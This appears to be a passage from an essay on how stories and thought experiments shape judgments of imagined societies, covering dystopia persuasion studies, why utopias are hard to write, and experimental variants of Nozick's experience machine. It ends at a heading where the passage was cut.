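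Stories may not persuade better than a plain statement of the same content. In the 14 comparisons that tested this, stories were more persuasive by 0.23 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. Oschatz and Marker, in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found that stories had a lasting advantage in changing attitudes and intentions but none in changing beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics changed beliefs more than stories did. Much of fiction's influence may come from the number of people who choose to read or watch it.

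Rahmani and colleagues also mention, in a footnote, that few experiments have found stories changing people's broad values. The changes they find are usually in attitudes to the particular issue in the story. So a film about one mistreated group may well reduce prejudice against that group, but we have little evidence that a novel can change how much its readers value comfort or freedom in general.

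### Dystopian fiction and political violence

The experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) are the closest to the question of how people judge imagined societies. Participants read about 1,700 words from *The Hunger Games* and watched nearly 18 minutes of clips from the films. In the series, a rich capital forces children from poor districts to kill each other on television, and a girl, Katniss, becomes the face of a rebellion. Participants then rated how justified various actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust", on a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

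The first study used 272 American adults and included a second dystopia, *Divergent*. The other two used about 700 college-age people. The table gives average ratings, with the comparison group first and the dystopia group second.

| Study and comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no media, then *The Hunger Games* | 12 → 20 | 13 → 22 |
| 1: no media, then *Divergent* | 12 → 18 | 13 → 24 |
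| 2: no media, then *The Hunger Games* | 24 → 31 | 22 → 31 |
| 3: no media, then *The Hunger Games* | 25 → 30 | 24 → 29 |
| 3: news of real protests, then *The Hunger Games* | 23 → 30 | 23 → 29 |
| All three: no media, then *The Hunger Games* | 21 → 27 | 20 → 27 |

Approval of civil disobedience was about the same with the story (73) as without it (74). Jones and Paris also found no sign that dystopias make people trust politicians less, a common worry about the genre.

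Violence on screen doesn't seem to explain the results. In the second study, another group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, and their approval of political violence didn't rise significantly. In the third, real news stories and footage of the Thai anti-government protests of 2013 and 2014 also had little effect. Jones and Paris conclude on the politics website Good Authority that fiction is sometimes more powerful than real news. However, viewers found the news much less inspiring and exciting than *The Hunger Games*, so a gripping documentary might have had as much effect as the film.

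The third study is only a partial replication. *The Hunger Games* group was about five points above the group that saw nothing, and neither difference was significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach. The differences look stronger when the comparison is with the group that saw the Thai news. Five points is close to the pooled result, so the study may just have been too small, but the evidence comes mainly from the first two studies.

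Other dystopian themes may affect people's attitudes less. Jones and Paris cite work by Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who found that science fiction about killer robots didn't affect the general public's attitudes to autonomous weapons, though it seemed to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction.

*The Hunger Games* is also very different from a novel about a contented society. Its people are hungry and frightened, and readers need no persuading to dislike their government. The experiments measured whether people accept rebellion against injustice, not whether they think any kind of future would be good. A similar experiment with a story about comfortable, satisfied citizens would be much more useful for studying what futures people consider good.

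We can't easily tell whether the people who moved seven points towards armed rebellion were now closer to the truth. Perhaps they had been too complacent, and the story reminded them that some governments are bad enough to fight. Or perhaps they were generalising from a case in which the novelist had made the rulers monstrous and the rebels sympathetic. To find out, we would have to compare the results of real rebellions against unjust governments with the results of the alternatives. A novel in which the rebels ended up installing a worse government might have moved the same readers the other way, even though the facts about rebellion would have been the same.

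## Why bad worlds are easier to write than good ones

Societies like the one in *The Hunger Games* are common in fiction, and very good societies are rare. In Greenberg's podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says most people could name several dystopias, such as *1984* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, but would have trouble naming a single utopia. He also thinks you wouldn't want to live in most of the utopias that authors have attempted. Authors might avoid very good societies, or describe them badly, for several reasons other than that such societies are impossible or wouldn't be much fun to live in.

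### Happiness as relief

George Orwell suggested one of these reasons in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, published under the name John Freeman in the Christmas Eve 1943 issue of *Tribune*, a British left-wing weekly. The essay begins with Charles Dickens, whom Orwell considers almost unique among modern writers in making happiness convincing. In *A Christmas Carol*, the Cratchits, a poor family, are in high spirits at Christmas dinner because, for once, nobody will go hungry. "The wolf is at the door, but he is wagging his tail," Orwell writes. He thinks we believe in the family's happiness because it is incomplete and Christmas comes only once a year.

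Orwell admires Jonathan Swift enormously but thinks he fails where Dickens succeeds. Most of *Gulliver's Travels* is a fierce attack on human society, but in the last part Gulliver meets the Houyhnhnms, intelligent horses with no human failings. They never quarrel, choose their mates on eugenic principles, avoid strong affection, and seem rather glad to die. Swift meant readers to admire them, but Orwell finds them dreary. He has the same complaint about heaven. Preachers can terrify a congregation with a detailed hell, but they fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

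Orwell's explanation is that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't even imagine it, except by contrast with something worse. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. The man would be delighted if the pain stopped, but people who have never had toothache aren't delighted about it.

This would explain why ideas of paradise change over time. Poor, overworked people imagined heaven as endless rest in a place paved with gold. Bostrom makes a similar point about the Land of Cockayne, a fantasy of constant feasting that would have thrilled a medieval peasant but sounds less marvellous to people who have plenty to eat.

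Orwell's evidence is the books he had read and how they struck him. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* left him with an impression of "watery melancholy", but a reader who loves the book could reasonably reject that part of his evidence. Orwell also conflates the claim that happiness is hard to describe without contrast with the claim that it doesn't last without contrast. The second claim, if true, would be bad news for anyone living in a comfortable future. Swift's failure with the Houyhnhnms is some evidence that happiness is hard to describe, but they are fictional, so it isn't evidence that real happiness fades.

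In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky mentions people with congenital analgesia, who never feel physical pain. If removing pain turned the weakest pleasures into the new pain, these people should find a dull afternoon unbearable, and Yudkowsky has never heard that they do. But this is only an absence of reports, and people who can't feel a burn can presumably still feel grief, so their lives have some contrast.

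Orwell thought socialists should carry on even though utopias are unappealing. He pointed out that humanity wanted peace, although it had never experienced peace and couldn't say exactly what it would be like. "Detailed prophecy is not our business", he wrote. He thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, and that happiness might only ever be a by-product.

### What a plot needs

Yudkowsky agrees that every utopia so far has been a place where you wouldn't want to live, but he explains this partly by what stories require. Books on how to write say that stories need conflict. The novelist Orson Scott Card says that "stories are about people's pain", and the writing teacher Jack Bickham says that "every scene must end in disaster". As a child, Yudkowsky couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters, as he wanted them to in real life. He thinks some successful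 authors return to this habit late in their careers, and that the results are excruciating to read.

The best story and the best life therefore meet different criteria. Yudkowsky's examples of great stories include the *Iliad*, *Romeo and Juliet* and *The Godfather*, all of which are tragic. Most people go for years without facing the kind of violence found in these stories, and their lives don't seem emptier for it.

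*How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* scores characters in the 20 most profitable films, adding a point for each scene they win and subtracting one for each scene they lose. In the great majority of the films, the villain is ahead at the end, which fits Bickham's rule. This is a rough count from a small sample, and as the author says, there are many other ways to score a scene.

Yudkowsky also thinks that pain is easier to produce than pleasure. A novice can cause intense pain with one kick, while even an expert might need hours to produce an equally intense pleasure, and he knows of no ordinary way to make someone feel as good as torture in the witch trials made people feel bad. The problem is worse in fiction because readers are distant from the events, so writers have to exaggerate everything to about ten times its natural volume, and Yudkowsky suspects that happiness "can't shout loud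 enough". If so, an author who worked equally hard on a heaven and a hell would probably make the hell more gripping, however good the heaven was.

### How the shelves fill with dystopias

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten stories about bad worlds succeeds with publishers and readers, but only one in a hundred stories about good worlds does. If authors write 1,000 of each, 100 stories about bad worlds and 10 about good worlds succeed, so 91% of the successful stories are about bad worlds. Even if authors wrote nine stories about good worlds for every one about a bad world, slightly more than half of the successful ones would be about bad worlds. None of these figures depends on what the future will be like.

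Perhaps authors have some insight into the future and it affects what they write. Suppose that 60% of their stories are about good worlds if the future will be good, and 40% if it will be bad. For every 1,000 stories, we get:

| | If the future will be good | If the future will be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good-world stories written | 600 | 400 |
| Bad-world stories written | 400 | 600 |
| Good-world stories that succeed | 6 | 4 |
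| Bad-world stories that succeed | 40 | 60 |
| Bad worlds as a share of successes | 87% | 94% |

Most successful books would be dystopias whether the future will be bad (94%) or good (87%). Picking a dystopia at random from these books therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08 in favour of a bad future, which is almost no evidence. The ratio would be 1.5 if you could pick from everything written, where dystopias would make up 60% of books if the future will be bad and 40% if it will be good. Picking a utopia from the successful books would be better evidence, with a ratio of about 2 in favour of a good future.

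Correcting for this selection effect would require the real success rates, which nobody knows. If we knew that one in 100 utopias and one in 10 dystopias succeeded, we could multiply the successful utopias by 100 and the successful dystopias by 10 to estimate how many of each had been written. But this would still miss the good worlds that authors abandoned before writing a page, and there are probably many of these, because authors have some idea of what sells.

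Selection by readers can explain why utopias are scarce, but it doesn't easily explain why the surviving ones are unappealing. If readers choose utopias partly for their appeal, the few that succeed should be unusually appealing.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* argues that utopias described in detail put people off because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. Of these three complaints, Orwell's essay comes closest to the one about dullness.

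Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. He quotes Wikipedia's summary instead of the novel, which helps his case because readers don't expect a summary to have a gripping plot. Members work about four hours a day and can choose a new place to work every morning. They have plenty of food and sleep, and spend their free time on things like music, books, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but he can't help picturing fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. He starts to imagine brainwashing when he reads that the community raises children collectively, treats personal thanks as taboo and has counsellors to help members follow the "Walden Code".

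The summary doesn't mention fake smiles. Karnofsky supplied them himself, so he is partly reacting to a world of his own invention.

A world without conflict sounds dull because people get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and many friendships depend on shared trouble or on jokes at someone's expense. It sounds homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of living. Plenty of people would enjoy an afternoon of tennis, but if everyone in the book seems to be playing, readers may wonder what happens to people who hate it. And it sounds alien because we value many things about our present lives that we couldn't list, so something always seems to be missing from an invented world. Karnofsky thinks *Brave New World* gets much of its effect by exaggerating these qualities. He also thinks today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia if described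 to most people a thousand years ago, even though it's probably much better than theirs.

The sameness of good worlds in fiction is mostly a limitation of books, since a real society of millions would contain far more variety than a novelist has room for. Their dullness is harder to dismiss, because a real society could run short of challenges.

An author can avoid homogeneity by not describing daily life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a framework in which people form voluntary communities, and anyone who is unhappy can leave and start another. Readers can imagine keeping whatever they like about their own lives. But Karnofsky says that such an abstract utopia is hard to picture and so isn't very compelling, and that making it more concrete brings the other faults back.

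Karnofsky also ran a survey in which several hundred people rated descriptions of utopias, some of which he had written, on a five-point scale. No full description averaged as high as 4. The best one resembled Nozick's: people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, and everyone is wealthy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Karnofsky was surprised that this one won and that his government-focused utopia did very badly, because most respondents were on the political left. The promise of wealth and fulfilment probably helped the winner, though a version without it still came third.

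Single features did much better. In Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*, "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher. Each of these is the absence of something bad, which is what Orwell would expect people with toothache to ask for. They are also short, and a longer description gives readers more chances to find something they dislike, so a full utopia could score badly even if most people liked nearly every part of it.

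An average can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents give a world 5 and the other half give it 2, it scores 3.5, the same as a world that half rate 4 and half rate 3. The low scores might therefore mean only that no single world suits everyone, which is much less discouraging than if nobody liked any of them.

*Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives some support to this reading. It examined the utopian visions of ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. A majority of participants converged on a few visions, labelled Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious, though the proportions differed between countries. People evidently do have positive ideas about a good society, and they share many of them across cultures. But someone with a Primitivist vision would presumably be unhappy in a Futurist's ideal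 society, and it is much easier to agree on an outline than on the details of daily life.

### From a world without cancer to endless pleasure

To solve this, Karnofsky lays out a range of utopias and lets readers look for a point they like. At the conservative end, everything is as it is now, except that cancer doesn't exist. You could also remove hunger, other diseases and racism. Almost nobody would object to this world, but it isn't very inspiring. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would consider a dystopia.

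In between, Karnofsky describes a world in which everyone is healthy and physically safe and has enough to live on, and people spend their time making and enjoying art, games and science. One artwork is a "song" in which you live through about fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, and then walk into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right music. People in this world still envy each other, argue about taste and fail to get the careers they want. In a more radical version, meditation has made nearly everyone calmer and kinder, and he admits that this already sounds a little duller, more homogeneous and more alien.

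He also imagines a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds, where people choose a door and decide in advance how they'll reconsider the choice. He finds this more satisfying than any of the four worlds on its own.

Bostrom describes a pattern similar to Greenberg's. The present world would seem better without childhood leukaemia, but if you keep adding improvements, you eventually reach a world that no longer seems attractive. He compares this to plastic surgery, where removing a large wart probably improves someone's face, but after enough supposed improvements the face looks wrong.

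This is puzzling, because if every step improves on the world before it, the last world must be better than the first. Anyone who prefers the first has to say either that one of the steps made things worse or that they have misjudged the last world. The plastic surgery comparison suggests that a step made things worse, since a change that suits today's face might spoil one that has already had twenty operations. Removing disappointment might improve an ordinary life, for example, but leave nothing at stake in a life that has already lost its dangers. Karnofsky gives more weight to misjudgement. He points out that much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, who might have felt fine about it after living through the changes one at a time.

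Most of these worlds are *concrete* utopias, made up of things people can already picture, and they may be far too modest. Bostrom once imagined great apes discussing whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. Humans can have unlimited bananas, but the apes would have missed most of what is good about being human. *Sublime* utopias are based on the idea that a very good future may be beyond our present understanding. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) asks readers to remember the best moments of their lives and imagine going much further in that direction.

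A sublime utopia avoids the apes' mistake, but it can lose its emotional appeal because it gives readers so little to picture. Vagueness weakens descriptions of hell too, since "separation from God" is much less frightening than torture. So some of the trouble with heaven may come from vague writing rather than from happiness itself.

The appeal to our best moments is somewhat persuasive, because if people have had experiences far better than ordinary life, then experiences that good are possible. Orwell could fairly reply that these experiences were brief and felt so good partly because they contrasted with ordinary life.

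### Whether a good world needs stories

Yudkowsky used to think authors had a good excuse for avoiding utopia, because if an AI could safely grant everyone's wishes, nobody would have problems and there would be nothing to write about. He later decided that this should have bothered him more. If he couldn't think of a single story he'd want to read about such a future, perhaps that was because he wouldn't want to live in it.

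War and tyranny provide excellent material for stories, so a world with no stories worth telling is more likely to be peaceful than terrible. Judging a world by its stories is more plausible if we compare only comfortable worlds with each other, because comfortable people with difficult projects that could fail are more likely to inspire a good story than those with nothing to attempt. Yudkowsky suggests that readers of a story in which everything goes right may be missing *striving*, which doesn't require pain or disaster. He also considers the possibility that our discomfort with such stories is a pointless quirk of the brain that a future society could remove.

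He is drawn to a future that still has broken legs and broken hearts but no longer has the kind of suffering that destroys people. You could write stories about that world. But he admits that he may prefer it only because it's a smaller change from the present.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers an extreme version of the problem, a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review mentions some of the book's examples, such as tiny robots that could keep you fit while you slept and brain editing that could replace studying. Bostrom compares practical needs, such as earning money for rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He wonders what would give shape to people's lives without such needs.

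He still thinks that life in a solved world could be wonderful. People could feel enormous pleasure, which he believes we dismiss too quickly, and they could take that pleasure in beauty or in understanding the truth. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. For example, a golfer's goal is to get a ball into 18 holes using only a club, so carrying the ball there by hand wouldn't count. People in a solved world could similarly set goals that rule out help from machines.

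Bostrom is less certain that such a life would stay interesting. After a few decades of study, you might get nothing new from Shakespeare. But he thinks simpler pleasures are renewable, and that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

Purpose may be harder to keep than enjoyment. Hammerton explains that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, and people in a solved world could no longer do that. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton thinks Bostrom has found at least one plausible theory on which these lives would be meaningful, but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

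Scott Alexander has a different complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. *Deep Utopia* includes stories about a fox and a space heater, but as far as he can tell, none of its stories takes place in a deep utopia. He calls this an important failure, because he thinks a fair test of Bostrom's vision is whether anyone can write a story about people there whose lives we'd recognise as happy and meaningful. After finishing the book, he wasn't sure he could write one himself.

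His most convincing objections come from filling in the details that a story would need. As a philosopher, Bostrom can suggest sport as a source of purpose without describing a match, but a novelist would have to describe one. If scientists could calculate from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in a year's time, weightlifting would become a contest among a few genetically gifted people over who followed the programme most perfectly. Somebody would lose because they missed a session for their mother's funeral.

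Trying to write a story is therefore a good way to find out whether an imagined world would work. But the evidence against the solved world is the problem with weightlifting, which would count just as much if Alexander had discovered it some other way. An author's failure to write the story is mainly evidence about the author if the only reason for it is that a life without limitations is so hard to imagine.

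### Iain M. Banks's Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks may have come closer than anyone to passing Alexander's test. His Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a spacefaring civilisation without scarcity, governed by vastly intelligent machines called Minds. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale. Banks would gladly have lived there, and The New Atlantis quotes him calling it "my secular heaven".

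Banks's Culture novels show that an author can build successful stories around a society he would like to live in, but they usually avoid its ordinary life. Banks told io9 that nearly all of the Culture's business is "totally, boringly peaceful", and that he concentrates on the violent parts because they have the most vivid stories. He often tells the story through people who distrust the Culture, since books that only praised it would "induce nothing but yawns". Karnofsky says much the same about these novels and *Star Trek*, where most of the action involves hostile civilisations.

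Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued about whether this was cheating. One complained that the novels follow only the tiny minority of humans the Minds pick for dangerous work. Another replied that ordinary citizens also appear, going to parties, raising families and learning to play almost impossible music. In *Look to Windward*, some go lava surfing without backing up their minds, so an accident could kill them permanently.

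Jacobs sees signs of trouble in characters who "try to restore unpredictability and drama to their lives". The lava surfers might be missing something, or Banks might just have needed something exciting to happen. Banks's interview with io9 partly supports Jacobs. In it, Banks says that the Culture and its equals have "nothing more of true substance to win", and that less advanced civilisations may find life more rewarding because they still have important things to accomplish.

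Other commenters thought writers could tell stories about comfortable people without wars or disasters. One suggested P. G. Wodehouse, whose hero Bertie Wooster can buy anything he wants, never needs to work, and is constantly in romantic difficulties. Another mentioned Jane Austen's gentry, who compete for status and affection. The success of these books suggests that readers can do without danger. It doesn't guarantee that a utopia would be equally entertaining, because Wodehouse and Austen wrote about a few rich people in a very unequal society. One commenter thought that middle-class people today already live in something close to a utopia without scarcity. But this commenter's own daily dramas were so small that they "would make a lousy book".

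## How intuition pumps work and how they can be tested

Philosophers also use invented stories to ask whether a happy, comfortable life could be missing something. Daniel Dennett named such stories "intuition pumps" and promoted a way of testing them.

### From persuader to thinking tool

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980, in a reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to match symbols with other symbols. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand language merely by running a program, however good its answers were.

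In the reply, quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Dennett wrote that an intuition pump is typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool" and not "an engine of discovery". People use one to convince others of something they themselves believe they have already seen. Dennett loved using intuition pumps, but he thought Searle's relied on a misleading description. In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he says of them, "They're not arguments, they're stories," and admits that he first used the term derogatorily.

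Dennett viewed intuition pumps more favorably in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. He explained that a good pump directs readers to the important features of a problem and keeps them from getting lost in the details. He saw nothing wrong with that in principle, though he warned that people often misuse pumps without meaning to. By 2013 he had written a book of them. Goldberg's *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett* quotes its definition: "little stories designed to provoke a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition". He now thought they could help people find things out. If the intuition is reliable, it can save us from a tempting mistake, and if it seems dubious, we can look for the faulty assumption behind the story.

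### Turning the knobs

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who edited *The Mind's I* (1981) with Dennett, suggested testing an intuition pump by "turning the knobs", which means changing the details of the story to see whether the intuition remains.

Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five features of the Chinese room that can be varied: what the system is made of, how accurately it imitates a mind, how big it is, who is inside, and how fast they work. Dennett's 2013 book concentrates on another, the level at which we describe the program. It is hard to see where any understanding could be when you picture a man shuffling bits of paper, but once you picture the enormous program that a real conversation would require, it's no longer obvious that the system as a whole understands nothing. Dennett infers only that Searle hasn't shown it to be impossible for such a program to understand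 Chinese.

Hofstadter complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" makes people underestimate the program's size. But he misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle protested that this completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett replied that if such a tiny change can determine whether a thought experiment works, readers ought to know about it.

It helps to change one detail at a time, because if you change two and the verdict changes, you can't tell which was responsible. You also need some idea of which details *should* matter. Suppose someone dislikes a novel's contented society, and we rewrite the book with a friendly narrator but leave the society alone. If the dislike disappears, it was a reaction to the narrator's tone, which discredits it as a judgment of the society. If the dislike instead disappears when we let the citizens leave whenever they want, the reader has probably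 discovered an objection to coercion, and the intuition isn't discredited.

Leaving out details doesn't avoid the problem. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers explains that people judge a new situation by unconsciously comparing it with their past experience. They match a very short thought experiment to the most similar real situation and fill in the features the philosopher left out. If you read about a machine that never fails, your reaction will still draw on your experience of computers crashing.

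### How an imagined case could teach us anything

Thought experiments are puzzling because we can learn from them without observing anything new. Philosophers often discuss this using a case from Galileo. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If Aristotle were right, the light stone would slow the heavy one, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. It can't do both, and Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed.

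John Norton thinks that thought experiments are arguments presented as imagined cases. The imagined details make the reasoning easier to follow, but the argument would prove just as much if written out as premises and a conclusion. On this view, an imagined case is exactly as trustworthy as its premises.

Tamar Gendler thinks that imagining a case contributes something beyond the logical argument. An Aristotelian could escape Galileo's contradiction about falling stones by claiming that their speed depends on how tightly someone ties them together. Logic doesn't rule this out, but it seems absurd to anyone who pictures the stones, because they have handled objects all their lives. Imagining the case reorganises what they already know. In the same way, you can work out whether four elephants would fit in your neighbour's living room by picturing it, even if you have never considered the question.

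James Robert Brown goes further and holds that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, let us grasp a law of nature directly, much as some mathematicians believe they can perceive mathematical truths. But real insight is hard to tell from false insight, since Lucretius's mistaken argument that space must be infinite probably felt like insight too.

Brown developed his view to explain physics, and saying that we can simply see whether a way of life is good takes it a step further. Gendler's account seems to fit questions of value best, since imagining a strange life might well show you what you already care about. But if that knowledge comes from everything you have absorbed, it will also reflect your fears and habits. Norton's advice to write out the argument helps here, because it shows which premises you might be accepting because of those fears.

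### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), Nozick asks whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He imagines that "superduper neuropsychologists" could make you think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, you would believe it was all real.

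Nozick tries to exclude several irrelevant reasons for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside, and he sets aside the question of who would service the machines. A few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't count for much against a lifetime of bliss. In a 1989 version, friendly aliens provide the machines, and you plug in for the rest of your life. Nozick adds that he is asking whether life in the machine would be the best possible life, or tied for the best, not whether it would be better than torture.

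Nozick is arguing against *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The case applies equally to any other theory on which only experiences count. Nozick thinks we would refuse because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made world. Someone who has spent years in the tank, he says, is an "indeterminate blob" who isn't brave, kind or witty.

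Nozick also varies his own thought experiment. He adds a "transformation machine", which would make you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a "result machine", which would produce any effect on the world that you would have produced. He finds these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us, and suggests that we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

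Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, lay out the argument in the way Norton recommends. In shortened form, it goes:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than real life.
2. Most reasonable people would still refuse it, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that they value reality for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality makes a life better.
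5. So hedonism is false.

Steps 3 and 4 both depend on there being no better explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth too, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. The experiments mostly concern step 3.

### Why people say they would refuse

Most people refuse Nozick's machine as he described it. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the 1974 version to 79 people, and only 16% said they would plug in. Philosophers answered similarly in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, where 13% of 1,642 accepted or leaned towards entering and 77% refusing.

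But many people in Weijers's study refused for reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused rejected part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would break down or not deliver the promised bliss. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a sensible worry about the 1974 version but is unrelated to the value of reality. Weijers also classed 10% of the refusals as overreactions because people called the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair, since the artificiality of life in the machine is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

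These misreadings can't explain the whole result. About 66 of the 79 people refused. If we discard the 34% of refusers who rejected part of the set-up, about 44 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so 77% still refused. But this calculation takes people's stated reasons at face value, and Weijers argues that we have little access to the real causes of our intuitions. Someone who feels uneasy about the tank might say "reality matters" because it's the first respectable reason that comes to mind.

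Films may add to the unease. In *The Matrix*, hostile machines have conquered and enslaved the people in the simulation, so readers who think of the film may be objecting to slavery. Nozick's friendly aliens remove this objection only if readers can forget the film.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr gave several versions of the case to philosophers and to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or embellished the set-up, compared with 39% of the others. One philosopher refused because "Gf would be sad". The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions than the others'.

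The philosopher Ben Bramble, whose survey article *Experience Machine* (2016) discusses the case, provides an example. He objects that a machine couldn't supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence is too primitive to imitate people's conversation and expressions, but Nozick stipulates that it could. Bramble also worries that a machine that wiped your memory might replace you with somebody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this as another failure to accept the set-up. That is less convincing, because Nozick never says that you would survive as the same person, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".

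### What happens when the details change

People might also refuse because they are attached to the lives they have. The legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that we could test this by reversing the choice, and Felipe De Brigard did so in 2010. In his story, a man comes to your door and tells you that somebody plugged you into an experience machine by mistake. You can go back to reality, or he can erase your memory of the conversation and you can carry on as before.

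De Brigard asked students whether they would stay in an experience machine. He told some that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% of the prison group and 50% of the Monaco group would stay. Each group had only 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018).

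The prison version is a poor test of Nozick's claim, because he asked us not to compare the machine with something dreadful. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) defends the prison version by citing an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. They offered some people a machine that would save them from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences, and 26% chose to plug in, compared with 29% of those offered an ordinary experience machine. This result suggests that the misery of prison may not have mattered much, but De Brigard's own groups differed by 37 points when he replaced the prison with Monaco, which suggests that it did.

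The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students would keep the simulated lives they knew even though reality offers wealth as well as truth. With 24 people, though, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. In both versions, fear of a malfunction is less likely to put people off the machine, since it has apparently worked all their lives. But people are still attached to their present lives, and that attachment now inclines them to stay in the machine.

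Weijers tried to balance this attachment by asking 82 people to advise a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told participants to assume that the machine always works perfectly, ignore the effects on Boris's family, and consider only what is best for Boris. About 55% recommended the machine.

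Weijers reached this version in stages, much as Hofstadter recommends:

- Clearing up features such as the two-year breaks and doubts about the machine added 16 percentage points to the share choosing it.
- Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added another 12.
- Splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more.

The last two changes were barely statistically significant, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Together, the results suggest that a good part of the original refusals came from fear of the machine and from *status quo bias*, which means overrating an option because it is the existing state of affairs.

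Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar and less frightening than a tank. But this pill changes only how you feel, so you would still see the real world and talk to real people. Someone who values reality could take the pill and still refuse the machine, so the result doesn't count against Nozick.

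### Real families and simulated ones

The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students might have been unwilling to lose their friends and families, whether or not those people were real. Weijers tested this in two further surveys. He told 140 Americans that they had already tried an experience machine, that it was vastly more enjoyable than real life, and that they would meet improved versions of their favourite people there. Of these, 42% thought that accepting a permanent place was best for them. He told another 101 people the same, but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could never be contacted again. This time 68% would accept.

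Weijers takes this to show that reality is worth much less to people without their families. That seems right, but it doesn't help hedonism as much as he implies. The machine offers the *experience* of a loving family in both surveys, so if only experience matters, it should make no difference whether the real family is still outside. The people who changed their answer seem to want contact with their actual relatives, which is one of the things Nozick said a machine couldn't give them. Some may have been thinking of their duties, although the instructions told them not to.

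In his 2013 article, Weijers calls it irrational to prefer real family ties to simulated ones that feel the same or better. But that preference is irrational only if how the ties feel is all that matters, which is what the thought experiment is supposed to test. Attachment to one's present life is therefore a difficult feature of the thought experiment to vary, since some of it may be bias and some may be love for particular people.

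Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to plug in. He examined many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so these findings may be due to chance.

### Whether the variants ask the same question

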